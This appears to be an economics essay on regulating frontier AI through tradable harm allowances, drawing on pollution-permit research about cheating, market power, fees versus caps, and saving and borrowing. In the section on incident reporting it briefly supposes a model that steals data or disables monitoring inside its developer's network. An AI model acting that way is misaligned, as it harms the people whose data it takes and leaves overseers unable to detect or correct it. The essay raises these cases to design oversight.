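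If the scheme counts only disasters, most developers will record nothing in most years. A developer with a 1 percent chance each year of causing 1,000 units of harm causes 10 units a year on average. But in 99 years out of 100 it causes none, and it can sell or save all its allowances. If it receives 10 allowances a year, it would need 100 years' worth to cover one disaster. Counting smaller incidents and near misses would give more frequent evidence of the risk of disaster, as long as the same precautions prevent both small and large incidents.

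Another difficulty is that a developer may discover an incident long after it happens, and California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only at discovery. Suppose a model steals data in March of the first year and its developer finds out in June of the third. By then the developer has settled its accounts for the first year and perhaps sold its spare allowances. The regulator could count the harm in the year of discovery, but a developer with a shrinking business might have too few allowances left, or might no longer exist.

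The most serious problem is that developers may conceal incidents. Under today's laws, reporting an incident may bring bad publicity and awkward questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what further consequences company reports will have. Under an allowance scheme, a developer has to pay for a reported incident, and it can avoid paying by hiding the incident or by not monitoring closely enough to discover it.

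Incidents that affect outsiders are harder to hide. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack entirely secret. But if a model disables monitoring inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to complain. An incident-based scheme would therefore need compulsory monitoring, protection for employees who report incidents, and a much larger penalty for a false report than for an allowance shortfall.

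Incidents may be more useful, at least at first, as a check on estimated risk. If a developer with a weight of 0.5 keeps having more incidents than developers with a weight of 1, its weight is probably too low. The regulator could raise the weight for later training runs without treating every incident as a debt. The developer would still have a reason to hide incidents, but a weaker one if a single report changed its weight only slightly.

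### Trading in an imperfect unit

Regulators have run at least one market without measuring the harm they wanted to limit. In Santiago, Chile, about 600 boilers, ovens and other fixed sources of air pollution needed permits for the particles they emitted. Continuous measurement cost too much, so inspectors checked each source's size and fuel once a year. The regulator could estimate how much a source emitted per hour of use, but not how many hours it ran. It therefore required each source to hold permits for the most it could emit.

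Montero (2005), in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, uses this case to ask whether trade still beats a uniform standard when the regulator sees only part of what matters. In his model, a firm produces output *q* and installs cleaning equipment that removes a share *x* of its pollution. Its true emissions are:

*e* = (1 − *x*) × *q*

The regulator observes *x* but not *q*. It has to calculate every firm's permits as though all firms had the same output, *Q*:

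*permits needed* = (1 − *x*) × *Q*

For example, suppose that without cleaning equipment, a boiler that runs constantly would emit 100 units a year and one that runs occasionally would emit 20. The regulator can't see how much they run, so it treats both as if they would emit 100. A uniform standard that requires each to remove half its pollution leaves true emissions of 50 + 10 = 60.

Suppose the regulator instead gives each owner 50 permits and allows trade. If the occasional boiler is cheap to clean and the busy one is expensive, the occasional boiler's owner removes all its pollution and sells its 50 permits to the busy boiler's owner, who removes nothing. The permits still add up to 100, but true emissions rise from 60 to 100. If the busy boiler is the cheaper one to clean, true emissions fall to 20.

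Montero finds that trade never costs firms more than the best uniform standard, but it can raise or lower emissions relative to that standard. Trade can be worse overall only if firms with high output tend to face high cleaning costs, as in the example, or if cleaning makes production more expensive, so that cleaner firms produce less than dirtier ones.

In his numerical examples, benefits to society after subtracting costs and pollution damage are 33 percent higher with trade than with the standard in a favourable case, and about 8 percent lower in an unfavourable one. Applying his formula to the unfavourable case shows that trade saves firms about 19 points in costs but adds about 25 points of pollution damage. Montero chose the parameters for illustration, so these figures don't predict the size of the effect in a real market.

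The parallel with AI is fairly close. Evaluators may be able to estimate a model's risk per use, but the regulator may not know how often people use it or for what. If the developer with the most users finds safeguards especially expensive, it will buy allowances while a smaller rival improves its safeguards. Actual harm then rises even though measured risk stays at the cap. The reverse is also plausible, because a large developer can spread the cost of designing a safeguard over many users. Montero's other condition could also apply, since some customers will move to developers with weaker safeguards if strict ones annoy them.

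His comparison includes no randomness, and firms cannot save or borrow. He also assumes that the regulator observes cleaning equipment perfectly, whereas evaluators can misjudge AI safeguards. Errors in risk weights therefore add to the problem he describes.

Montero also studies combining trade with a minimum standard that every firm must meet. In his unfavourable case, the best combination does about 2.6 percent better than the standard alone. In his favourable case, the minimum adds nothing, because trade already leads the right firms to do the cleaning. In the boiler example, suppose each owner must remove at least a quarter of its pollution. The busy boiler then needs 75 permits, which leaves 25 for the occasional one. True emissions are 75 + 5 = 80, compared with 100 under unrestricted trade.

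He suggests a similar remedy for cases where sources differ in the damage they do and the regulator cannot easily see the difference. Firms may trade, but none may exceed a set limit. Allowances that count only training compute have this problem. Suppose A and B each hold 10 compute allowances, and a unit of compute causes 0.5 units of harm at A and 1.5 at B. Total harm is 20. If B buys 4 allowances from A, total compute stays the same but harm rises to 24. With a limit of 12 units per developer, B can buy only 2, and harm rises only to 22. A regulator that suspected such a difference but could not measure it would have good reason to combine a compute market with a limit on each developer and a minimum set of safeguards for all.

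## When does trading beat a fixed limit or a fee?

Trade saves money when some developers can prevent harm more cheaply than others. Suppose A and B would each cause 12 units of harm without further safeguards. The cap is 20, so they must prevent four units between them. A can prevent up to four units at a cost of 50 each, while B would spend 150 on each. If each prevents two, A spends 100 and B spends 300, for a total of 400. If they trade so that A prevents all four, the total is 200. The public suffers 20 units of harm either way.

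Trade gives A a reason to do the extra work. A now causes 8 units, so it can sell 2 of its 10 allowances to B for 100 each. It spends 200 on safeguards and earns 200 from the sale, which leaves it 100 better off than under equal cuts. B spends 200 on allowances instead of 300 on safeguards, so it also gains 100. If both developers could prevent harm at the same cost, trade would save nothing.

*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) starts from a pessimistic result by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow showed that markets could in principle deal with harm to outsiders, but his method needed a separate market for each combination of type of harm, person causing it and person suffering it. Each market would have one buyer and one seller, so no competition would set a price. A permit market avoids this problem because all polluters trade the same permit. According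 to *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, Montgomery showed that such a market is cost-effective, a year after Baumol and Oates did the same for a uniform tax.

Under certain conditions, the final outcome doesn't depend on who receives the allowances at the start. *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* calls this the independence property. If B received all 20 allowances, it would keep 12 and sell 8 to A, and A would still make all four cuts. A would be much poorer, but the regulator can treat that as a question of fairness, separate from cost.

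A fee of 100 per unit of harm would also lead A to make four cuts and B to make none. But the regulator would have to choose the fee without knowing the developers' costs. At 40, neither developer would make any cuts, and at 160, B would start cutting too. The amount of harm under a fixed fee depends on those costs, whereas a cap fixes the amount and lets the price vary.

The cost argument for trade holds only if a unit of harm is equally bad wherever it arises, there are enough traders that none controls the price, and traders comply with the rules. Each condition would be hard to meet in a market for frontier AI allowances.

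### Different kinds of harm

Counting harm instead of compute stops allowances from moving to the developer whose compute is most dangerous, but a single market might still cover very different harms, such as break-ins and help with biological weapons. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that a fixed limit on each harm can work better than allowing trade between them, even if the regulator sets an exchange rate that reflects their expected damage. Such trade is never the best method if the benefit of preventing one harm doesn't depend on how much of the other remains.

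The regulator could run a separate market for each kind of harm, but each market would then have fewer buyers and sellers.

### A handful of traders

Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier regulation can concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Bornstein and Bedi already call the industry an oligopoly. With so few traders, a large developer can move the price of allowances by deciding how many to buy or sell.

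Hahn (1982), in *Market power and transferable property rights*, models a market in which one firm can influence the permit price. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, restates the result. A dominant seller keeps too many permits, which raises the price, and a dominant buyer buys too few, which lowers it. In both cases the industry spends more than it needs to. The starting allocation matters in such a market because the dominant firm has no trades to distort if it receives exactly as many permits as it will use.

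Malik adds that a dominant seller may leave permits unused. For example, suppose developer A holds 20 allowances but has switched to a safer technology and can use at most 12. Smaller developers will buy one allowance at 180, two at 160 each, three at 140 each, and so on. If A sells all 8 spare allowances, the price is 40 and it earns 320. If it sells only 5, the price is 100 and it earns 500. It therefore leaves 3 unused. Harm stays below the cap, but smaller developers spend more on safeguards or allowances than the regulator intended.

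In Malik's model this happens only if the firm starts with more permits than it could ever use. The firm never buys permits just to retire them. But the model leaves out competition for customers, and an AI developer might well pay to keep allowances away from a rival.

Saving would let A keep its 3 unsold allowances for later. Liski and Montero (2005) found that a large holder in a market for storable permits has no market power unless its share of the initial stock exceeds a critical level. They found no evidence of market power in the American sulfur dioxide market. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because the sulfur dioxide market has far more participants than an AI market would. A regulator could limit how many allowances one developer may hold, but a strict limit would also stop careful developers from saving them.

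### Cheating

A market can remain cost-effective even when firms cheat, but only if the regulator chooses its audits in a particular way. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, examines firms that pollute more than their permits allow and a regulator that can find out how much they actually pollute only by auditing them.

Suppose every developer faces the same audit probability and an allowance costs 100. If a cheating developer causes one more unit of harm and buys one more allowance, its shortfall and expected fine stay the same. It will therefore prevent a unit of harm if that costs less than 100, as an honest developer would. Total harm exceeds the cap, but developers still make the cheapest cuts first.

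This no longer works if the regulator audits larger developers more often. For a developer that cares only about its average profit, Malik's condition becomes:

*value of one more unit* = *r* + *φ* × *F*

Here *r* is the price of an allowance, *F* is the fine for the developer's current shortfall, and *φ* is the change in the audit probability when the developer causes one more unit of harm and buys an allowance to cover it. Suppose *r* is 100, *F* is 2,000 and *φ* is one percentage point. One more unit of harm then costs the developer 100 for the allowance and raises its expected fine by 20. This developer will spend up to 120 to prevent a unit of harm, while others stop at 100, so total costs are higher than necessary.

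Trade is cost-effective in Malik's model only if *φ* is zero for every firm. *φ* is zero if the audit probability is constant or depends only on the size of the shortfall. An AI regulator would probably want to audit the largest developers most, because their models could do the most damage. Doing so may be sensible, but it would lose some of the savings from trade.

Cheating usually lowers the price of allowances because cheaters buy fewer of them. In a small market, one cheater can change the price for everyone. A developer caught cheating may expect more audits and start buying more allowances. That raises the price, so honest developers have to revise their plans too.

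Malik's 2001 paper finds that a little cheating can be useful when one seller dominates the permit market. Firms that can cheat are less willing to pay a high price for permits, so the seller has less power over them. The cost savings can outweigh a small increase in pollution, but an AI regulator would be unwise to rely on this if the extra harm might be severe.

### When costs surprise the regulator

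With full information, a fee and a fixed limit can produce the same result. In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which works better when the regulator has to choose before it knows what firms' costs will be. He expresses the advantage of a fee as:

Δ = *σ*²*B*″ / (2*C*″²) + *σ*² / (2*C*″)

Δ is the expected net benefit under a fee minus the expected net benefit under a fixed limit, so the fee is better when Δ is positive. *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of preventing one more unit of harm. *C*″ is how quickly that cost rises as developers prevent more harm. *B*″ is how quickly the benefit of preventing one more unit changes. It is normally negative, because preventing further harm matters less once little harm remains.

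Under a fee, developers prevent less harm when prevention proves expensive and more when it proves cheap. This saves them *σ*²/(2*C*″). But it also makes the amount of harm unpredictable, and the *B*″ term in the formula is the resulting loss. The fee is better if marginal cost rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls.

Suppose the cost of preventing one more unit rises by 10 with each unit prevented, and the regulator's estimate of it is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. *C*″ is then 10 and *σ*² is 400. A fee leaves prevention 2 units above or below the target and saves developers 20 on average.

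If harm rises gently, the benefit of prevention might fall by only 2 with each extra unit. The loss from unpredictable harm is then 4, so the fee is better by 16. Scams might fit this case, if each new scam does roughly as much damage as the last. If harm rises steeply past a threshold, the benefit might fall by 30 with each extra unit near that threshold. The loss is then 60, and the fixed limit is better by 40. Attacks on hospitals would be an example, because neighbouring hospitals can take in patients only until they run out of beds.

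The regulator's uncertainty about the benefits of prevention doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally, but this assumes that costs and benefits vary independently. If a new AI ability makes safeguards both more expensive and more necessary, a fee will lead developers to cut back on safeguards when the public needs them most. Weitzman also points out that a badly chosen fee can do far more damage than a badly chosen limit. If damage rises very steeply past some threshold, even a small error in the fee can be disastrous. A regulator that doesn't know where such thresholds lie therefore has some reason to prefer a limit.

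#### Adding trade to the comparison

Weitzman's fixed limit applies to each producer separately, and producers cannot trade. Extending his calculation to a tradable cap shows when trade helps. Suppose ten developers are equal in size and the industry's cost of prevention rises as before. Their costs may differ from the regulator's estimates in the same direction, or independently of one another. The table shows each method's average gain over ten separate fixed limits.

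| | Harm rises gently | Harm rises steeply |
|---|---|---|
| Fee, same surprise for all | 16 | −40 |
| Tradable cap, same surprise for all | 0 | 0 |
| Fee, independent surprises | 19.6 | 14 |
| Tradable cap, independent surprises | 18 | 18 |

The ten developers gain from trading only if their costs differ, because those with cheap safeguards can then do more of the safeguarding while the total stays fixed. A fee also shifts safeguarding to these developers, and total harm varies less than before because many of the surprises cancel out. In this example, a tradable cap beats both a fixed limit and a fee only when costs differ and harm rises steeply.

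Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together to some extent. This reduces the advantage of trading over separate limits. The calculation also assumes that nobody controls the price and that developers can choose exactly how much harm to prevent, although luck would make harm vary under trading, fixed limits and fees.

Governments could each choose separately between setting a price and setting a quantity. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) considers several jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another. He finds that if their uncertainties are independent, each should apply the original prices-versus-quantities test to its own costs and benefits.

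### A cap with a price ceiling

A regulator can combine the two methods by offering to sell extra allowances at a fixed price. Suppose the price is 120 and A's cheap safeguard turns out not to work. B could still prevent four units at 150 each, but the developers will buy four extra allowances at 120 each. They spend 480 instead of 600, and harm is 24 units instead of 20.

The ceiling makes sense when the extra four units do only moderate damage. But near a dangerous threshold, it removes the cap's protection just when safeguards have become expensive. The regulator could limit the extra allowances to two, so that harm never exceeds 22, but the price could rise above 120 again once developers had bought them.

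A fixed fine can act as a price ceiling by accident. If a developer can pay a fine of 120 for each missing allowance and owe nothing more, it has no reason to pay more than 120 for an allowance. To protect the cap, the regulator must also make the developer replace the missing allowances later.

### Taxes, liability and fixed compute limits

The main alternatives for AI differ in how they treat bad luck and in what happens when a firm causes more damage than it can pay for.

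| | A careful developer has bad luck | A small firm causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on compute or tokens | Its tax bill stays the same | It has paid tax in advance, but probably far less than the damage |
| Liability with insurance | The insurer pays, and later premiums may rise | The insurer pays up to the policy's limit, and victims may bear the rest |
| Fixed compute limit | Its limit stays the same | The limit may have reduced the risk, but it provides no compensation |
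| Compute allowances | It needs no extra allowances | It has paid for its compute, but not for the damage |
| Harm allowances | It must find more allowances | It may go bankrupt before it can buy enough |

#### Taxes

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. At a 10 percent rate, a company would pay 10 cents in tax on $1 of tokens. Cloud providers would check the companies' token counts. If a check from outside the model failed, they would use a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the system more closely.

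Irwin and colleagues propose a tax to protect public revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. It would cover only sales to final consumers, so a business that used a model for dangerous research might pay nothing. A tax on training compute would be more like a compute allowance, but they think taxes on FLOP would threaten innovation more. Neither tax directly rewards a developer for making the same amount of computation safer.

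Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, emphasize the practical advantages of taxes. Governments already have tax collectors and auditors, and small firms can often meet new tax rules without hiring a compliance team. The revenue can pay for AI oversight. In the United States, Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, whereas other bills often need a larger majority in the Senate. The drawbacks include companies lobbying for favourable treatment and moving computation to places with lower taxes.

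A refundable deposit would give developers a stronger reason to take care. In one version that Bornstein and Bedi describe, a developer gets its deposit back with interest if its model has caused no safety problems after a set period. The regulator would already hold the money even if the developer later went bankrupt. But a small firm might struggle to raise the deposit, and a careful developer could lose it through bad luck.

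#### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, a developer pays compensation after its system causes harm. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, so the average damage is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removes the risk for $20 million a year is clearly worth buying. But if the developer owns only $500 million, it can lose no more than that, so its average loss from lawsuits is at most $5 million a year. On financial grounds, it won't buy the safeguard.

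Compulsory insurance could solve this. An insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge at least $100 million a year without the safeguard and very little with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. Insurance also spreads the cost of bad luck across many customers and years, much as trading, saving and borrowing can spread it between developers.

However, the insurer has to recognize which safeguards work, and it has few past claims to learn from because disasters are rare. If it charges everyone the same premium, careful developers get no reward. If it covers only the first $1 billion of damage, the small developer again has too little reason to worry about the remaining $9 billion. A regulator that set risk weights would have similar trouble measuring risk, but it could also forbid a training run that nobody was willing to insure.

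#### Fixed compute limits

Belfield describes rules under which training runs above 1e26 FLOP receive extra scrutiny. In time, developers might need approval before they begin, which regulators would refuse unless they were satisfied that the risk was low. A government could also bar developers from stockpiling large numbers of advanced chips unless they accepted oversight. Most small firms would stay below the threshold and face little extra work.

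A fixed limit gives up the gains from trade, but it avoids hoarding and manipulation of allowance prices. This tradeoff may be worthwhile when there are only five developers and their costs are similar. A limit is less attractive if one developer needs much more compute for a safe and valuable project while another has plenty to spare.

### Selling the right to endanger others

In December 1997, days after governments agreed on the Kyoto climate treaty, the political philosopher Michael Sandel attacked emissions trading in a *New York Times* essay called *It's Immoral to Buy the Right to Pollute*. He distinguished a fine, which expresses a community's judgment that someone has done wrong, from a fee, which is just a price. In his example, a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the fine as the cost of convenience has misunderstood what the fine is for. Sandel feared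 that trading would remove the stigma from pollution, let rich countries buy their way out of their duties, and weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that cooperation needs.

Defenders of trading reply that firms also have a right to pollute under a fixed limit, usually for free. Some pollution is an unavoidable result of useful work, so emitting a ton of carbon dioxide isn't like dropping litter. Trading doesn't raise the cap, and it can make a stricter cap affordable by reducing costs. In the opening example, equal cuts cost 400 and prevent four units of harm. If A makes its four cheap cuts and B makes one, they prevent five units for 350.

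These replies are less convincing for AI when the victims are easy to identify. If an AI system shuts down a hospital, the patients will not have agreed to the risk or received any of the money from the sale of the allowance. The law lets people impose some risks on others, for example by driving, but it does not let them buy the right to drive drunk, however much the fee would raise for road safety.

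An allowance scheme could follow the same principle. Every developer would have to meet minimum safeguards regardless of how many allowances it held, reckless conduct would remain a crime, and victims could still sue. Allowances would cover only the risk that remains after reasonable care. Some harms might stay outside the market. Faivre and Cen think harms to people's rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may be poor candidates for taxation, and the same concern applies to allowances.

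Sandel's objection is weakest when a developer took proper care but had bad luck, because that developer has done nothing that deserves stigma. But if the regulator cannot tell bad luck from carelessness, a careless developer can also escape blame by buying allowances.

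## How can saving and borrowing stand in for penalties when harm is random?

A fine works by giving developers a reason to spend more on safeguards beforehand, since it can't undo harm that has already happened. In Innes's argument, allowances can give developers the same incentive with far fewer fines, as long as an allowance keeps its value from one year to the next.

### The premises

The argument depends on the order of events. In Innes's model, as Hasegawa and Salant describe it, a firm decides how much to produce and how much pollution to prevent before it knows how much it will emit. Similarly, an AI developer decides how widely to release a model and how much to spend on testing before it knows how much harm the model will cause.

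Innes also assumes that total pollution is random, which is a stronger assumption than randomness at each firm. If hundreds of small firms had good and bad luck independently, their luck would mostly cancel out, and a market in a single year's allowances would do nearly as well as one with saving and borrowing.

Another premise is that sanctions are costly to impose, because officials have to establish the facts, lawyers argue over them, and some firms refuse to pay. The fine itself is no loss to society, since the government can spend the money. In *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, Stranlund (2006) points out that earlier work on enforcing permit markets ignored the costs of imposing sanctions. He finds that if the fine per missing permit is constant, the cheapest policy is one that makes every firm comply, because violations add to the cost of collecting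 fines and save nothing on monitoring. In his model, firms choose their emissions exactly, but a firm whose emissions depend partly on luck can try to comply and still fail.

Innes also takes it for granted that the regulator penalizes every shortfall. Stranlund and colleagues describe this as a simplification.

From these premises, Innes concludes that saving allowances is essential. In Cason and Gangadharan's summary of the result, regulation of uncertain emissions cannot be "first-best" without saving when enforcement is costly. First-best means that firms take exactly the right amount of care and nobody wastes money on enforcement. Lappi, in *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, describes the benefit more modestly as a lower administrative cost of sanctions.

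### Bad luck that trade can cover

Suppose developers A and B each receive 10 allowances a year and plan to cause 10 units of harm. The actual harm from each is equally likely to be 2 units higher or 2 units lower. If their outcomes are independent and they can't trade, each is 2 allowances short in half of all years, so their combined shortfall averages 2 allowances a year.

If they trade, they run short only when both are unlucky, which happens one year in four. They then lack 4 allowances, so the average shortage falls from 2 allowances a year to 1.

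Trade helps more when there are more developers. Five developers would together fall short by an average of 5 allowances a year without trade and 1.9 with it. The shortfall would drop from 10 to 2.5 for ten developers, and from 100 to 8 for a hundred. In a market of five to ten frontier developers, trade could remove roughly 60 to 75 percent of the shortfall, but only if incidents at different developers were independent.

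Cason and Gangadharan note that Mrozek and Keeler's model of such pooling assumes perfect enforcement and no saving. Mrozek and Keeler stress firms' expectations about the market. In the example, a developer that expects cheap allowances at the end of the year has less reason to take care at the beginning.

Trade can fail even when developers share only part of their luck. Suppose each developer's shock has two parts, one common to all developers and one its own, and each part adds or removes 1 unit. In a year when the common part is bad, every developer either exceeds its allowances by 2 or uses exactly its 10 allowances. Nobody has any to spare, so trade can't cover any shortfall. Cason and Gangadharan used a similar pattern in half of their laboratory sessions, where in each period either nobody had good luck or nobody had bad luck.

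### Bad luck that strikes everyone

Now suppose A and B always have the same luck. Total harm is 16 units in a good year and 24 in a bad one, and the regulator issues 20 allowances. Each unit of harm costs the public 100, so the regulator wants developers to prevent every unit they can for less than 100.

If allowances expire at the end of the year, their price swings between two extremes. In a good year 4 allowances go unused, so an extra one is worthless. In a bad year the developers lack 4, and each will pay anything up to the fine for one more. They choose their safeguards before they know which kind of year it will be, so what matters to them is the average of the two prices, which is half the fine. The fine must therefore be 200 to give an expected price of 100. More generally:

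*fine* = *intended price* / *chance of a shortage*

The regulator has to impose this fine in half of all years. The two developers together pay 800 in each bad year. If staff time and legal disputes cost 50 for each missing allowance, society loses 200 in a bad year, or an average of 100 a year, even though both developers took the right amount of care.

A lower fine would weaken the incentive. With a fine of 100, the expected price would be 50, and developers would skip any safeguard that costs more than 50 per unit. Issuing 24 allowances wouldn't help either. Nobody would be short at first, so allowances would be worthless, and developers would let harm rise until they ran short again.

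A higher fine can eliminate the shortages, but it makes developers spend more on preventing harm than the harm would have cost the public. Suppose the next unit of harm costs each developer 100 to prevent, and the cost rises steadily by 10 for each further unit. If the fine is well above 240, each developer will plan for only 8 units of harm, so that it has enough allowances even with bad luck. The regulator never has to collect a fine, but each developer spends 220 to prevent 2 units of harm that would have cost the public 200. Together they waste 40 a year, which is less than the 100 a year it costs to collect fines, so the regulator should prefer the higher fine if it can't allow saving. Larger shocks make the safety margin much more expensive. If bad luck could add 5 units of harm instead of 2, the waste would rise from 40 to 250 a year.

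Saving and borrowing can avoid both kinds of waste. Ignoring interest for now, suppose developers can exchange this year's allowances one for one with those of later years. In a good year, the 4 spare allowances keep their value because developers can use or sell them later. In a bad year, developers borrow 4 and pay no fine. One more unit of harm always uses up an allowance, from this year or a later one, so the price stays close to 100.

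The price of an allowance does rise slightly after a bad year. Suppose each developer owes 2 allowances and repays them over 20 years by planning for 0.1 units less harm each year. The next unit of harm then costs 101 to prevent, so the price rises to 101. Without saving and borrowing, it would have risen to 200.

The regulator could instead forgive bad luck by issuing 4 extra allowances whenever all developers exceed their limits together. But they may do so because they have all become careless, perhaps in a race to release new models, and the extra allowances would then reward carelessness. Under a borrowing rule, developers have to repay the 4 allowances whether the cause was bad luck or carelessness, so the regulator doesn't need to decide which it was.

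#### Random harm and random costs

The public suffers 24 units of harm in a bad year whether the developers pay fines or borrow. The harm has already happened by the time they borrow, so the loan affects only what they owe for it.

Much of the economics of saving permits deals with a different kind of uncertainty, where firms control their pollution exactly but don't know in advance what preventing it will cost. *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities* (Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer, 2012) explains that saving lets firms shift their obligations away from periods when costs are unexpectedly high. *Alternative Intertemporal Permit Trading Regimes with Stochastic Abatement Costs* (Feng and Zhao, 2002) finds that saving is more valuable when cost shocks common to the whole industry are larger. This supports the distinction between common and independent shocks but doesn't test Innes's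 result.

When the cost of safeguards varies unexpectedly, borrowing does change when harm occurs. If safeguards are expensive this year, a developer may cause more harm now and promise to cause less later. Hasegawa and Salant report that Yates and Cronshaw (2001) found this desirable, under certain conditions, only if the damage from each additional unit of pollution rises less steeply than the cost of preventing each additional unit. For AI, a regulator might therefore welcome borrowing after an unlucky year but worry about developers who plan a harmful year and borrow to cover it. The regulator would find it hard to allow the first kind of borrowing without also allowing the second.

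### What the fine still does

Borrowing gives a developer a reason to take care only if it expects to repay. If debts never fell due, an allowance would be worth nothing. The threat of a fine therefore still matters, even if the regulator rarely imposes one.

Suppose the scheme ends after 25 years, and developers then pay a fine of 200 for each allowance they still owe. At the start, the industry is as likely to finish with too few allowances as with too many. Because holders can keep allowances until the end, each one is already worth half of 200, or 100. The regulator imposes the fine at most once, compared with 12 or 13 times under yearly allowances.

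Lappi's model includes a similar final settlement. A firm that still owes permits on the last day is certain to pay a penalty higher than the market price. Firms in debt therefore do better to buy permits, and firms with spare permits do better to sell them, so every firm finishes with a balance of zero. This works because firms in the model control their emissions. If a common shock struck in the final year, every firm might want to buy permits and none would have any to sell.

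Fines in earlier years can be much smaller, provided that a firm with too few allowances must also give up later ones to make up the difference. Stranlund and colleagues work out how large the fine must be if firms report their emissions honestly:

*fine* > *price this year* − *price next year* / (1 + *interest rate*)

If an allowance costs 100 in both years and the interest rate is 5 percent, a developer that fails to buy one today saves 100 but loses a later allowance worth about 95.2 in today's money. Any fine above about 4.8 therefore makes buying cheaper. In the last year the regulator has no later allowance to take, so the fine must exceed the full price of 100.

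Real programmes have relied on much larger penalties. The sulfur dioxide penalty was $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars, while allowances had rarely cost more than $200, according to Stranlund's 2006 paper. Stranlund reports in *The Economics of Enforcing Market-Based Pollution Control* (2011) that in another American programme, the NOx Budget Trading Program for nitrogen oxides, a firm lost three of the next year's permits for every one it lacked. At a steady permit price of 100 and 5 percent interest, each missing permit would have cost the firm about 286.

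The three-for-one rule amounts to a loan at a very high interest rate. The Kyoto climate treaty had a milder version, under which a country that exceeded its limit lost 1.3 tons from the next period's limit for each ton of excess. Over a five-year period, that equals interest of a little over 5 percent a year. The Kyoto rate makes more sense than the American three-for-one rate for a developer that has taken care and had bad luck, as long as the regulator can be confident that the developer will repay.

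### Setting the exchange rate

One-for-one borrowing has a drawback when money earns interest. If the interest rate were 5 percent and the price of an allowance stayed at 100, a developer could borrow an allowance instead of buying one, bank the 100, and have 105 a year later to buy a replacement for 100. Every developer would want to do this, so demand for allowances would shift to later years, lowering today's price and raising later ones, until the price rose by 5 percent a year and the profit disappeared. Hasegawa and Salant credit this result to Rubin (1996), who assumed that firms could borrow freely.

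An allowance price that starts at 100 and rises by 5 percent a year passes 200 after 15 years. If a fixed fine of 200 served as a price ceiling, developers would then pay the fine and stop buying allowances. Lappi finds a similar weakness in fixed penalties for false reports, which may deter firms at first but fail as the permit price rises.

If a unit of harm is equally bad whenever it occurs, a rising price also leads developers to take too little care early on and too much later. Tying the exchange rate to the interest rate, as Kling and Rubin proposed, removes the gain from waiting, so the price can stay at 100.

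Kling and Rubin warned that this works only if each extra unit of pollution adds to the damage in a simple, regular way that doesn't change over time. Otherwise the regulator needs a more complicated exchange rate. Leiby and Rubin (2001), whom Hasegawa and Salant quote, found that to set this rate the regulator would have to know how much damage one more unit of pollution does and how quickly that is changing, which in turn requires knowledge of firms' costs. They conceded that a regulator might prefer to issue the right number of permits each year and forbid saving and borrowing. This objection is serious for an AI regulator, which would know much less about damage than an air-quality agency does. Interest is probably the best it could do, and Innes's first-best result would then hold only approximately.

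#### Why not charge a fee?

A steady price of 100 per unit of harm closely resembles a fee of 100. Under a fee, each developer would pay 800 in a good year and 1,200 in a bad one. Nobody could run short of allowances, so bad luck would never count as a violation. Hasegawa and Salant describe a 2005 model by Newell and colleagues in which a permit market exactly reproduces the results of a fee if the government can adjust both the exchange rate and the number of permits in the last period.

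The advantage of allowances over a fee is that their price adjusts when the regulator has misjudged developers' costs. Suppose safeguards turn out to be so expensive that developers facing a fee of 100 plan to cause 13 units of harm each instead of 10. Under a fee, they will do so every year until the regulator notices and raises the fee. Under an allowance scheme, they will each run up a debt of 3 allowances a year, and the price will rise as they see that they must eventually repay. But this works only if they believe the regulator will make them repay. If the regulator is likely to cancel large debts, the price won't rise enough and a fee would be simpler.

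### How much should a developer be able to borrow?

Good and bad years don't reliably cancel out. If each developer plans for 10 units of harm every year regardless of its balance, the balance wanders further and further from zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays, is:

2 × √*number of years*

After 25 years, the standard deviation of a careful developer's balance is 10 allowances, a full year's supply. The developer has about one chance in three of owing 10 or more at some point during that time. Paying interest in allowances makes the problem worse, because both savings and debts grow. At 5 percent interest, the standard deviation after 25 years is about 20 allowances.

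The regulator has to limit borrowing because a developer with a large debt may go out of business before repaying it, or lobby to have it cancelled. A scheme meant to continue indefinitely also has no final settlement, so debts only start to matter when they reach the limit.

Once developers reach the limit, fines return. Suppose a developer starts with no savings, plans for 10 units of harm every year and pays a fine for anything beyond its limit, which cancels that part of the debt. With a common shock of 2 units up or down and no interest, the number of fines depends on the rules as follows:

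| Rule | Average number of years with a fine, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No saving or borrowing | 12.5 |
| Saving only | 3.5 |
| Saving, and borrowing up to 2 allowances | 2.7 |
| Saving, and borrowing up to 4 | 2.0 |
| Saving, and borrowing up to 10 | 0.7 |
| Saving, and borrowing up to 20 | Less than 0.1 |

Saving alone eliminates more than 70 percent of the fines. This is encouraging because existing programmes allow little borrowing. Adding borrowing with a limit of 10 prevents most of the remaining fines, and that limit is roughly what the EU's rules have allowed in practice. Lappi notes that Quebec's system lets firms save and borrow freely within a three-year period.

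A regulator that doesn't want to lend allowances could give each developer a reserve of 10 extra allowances at the start. In this example, the reserve prevents the same number of fines as a borrowing limit of 10, and no developer can default on it. But developers might use the reserve for a riskier project before they had any bad luck.

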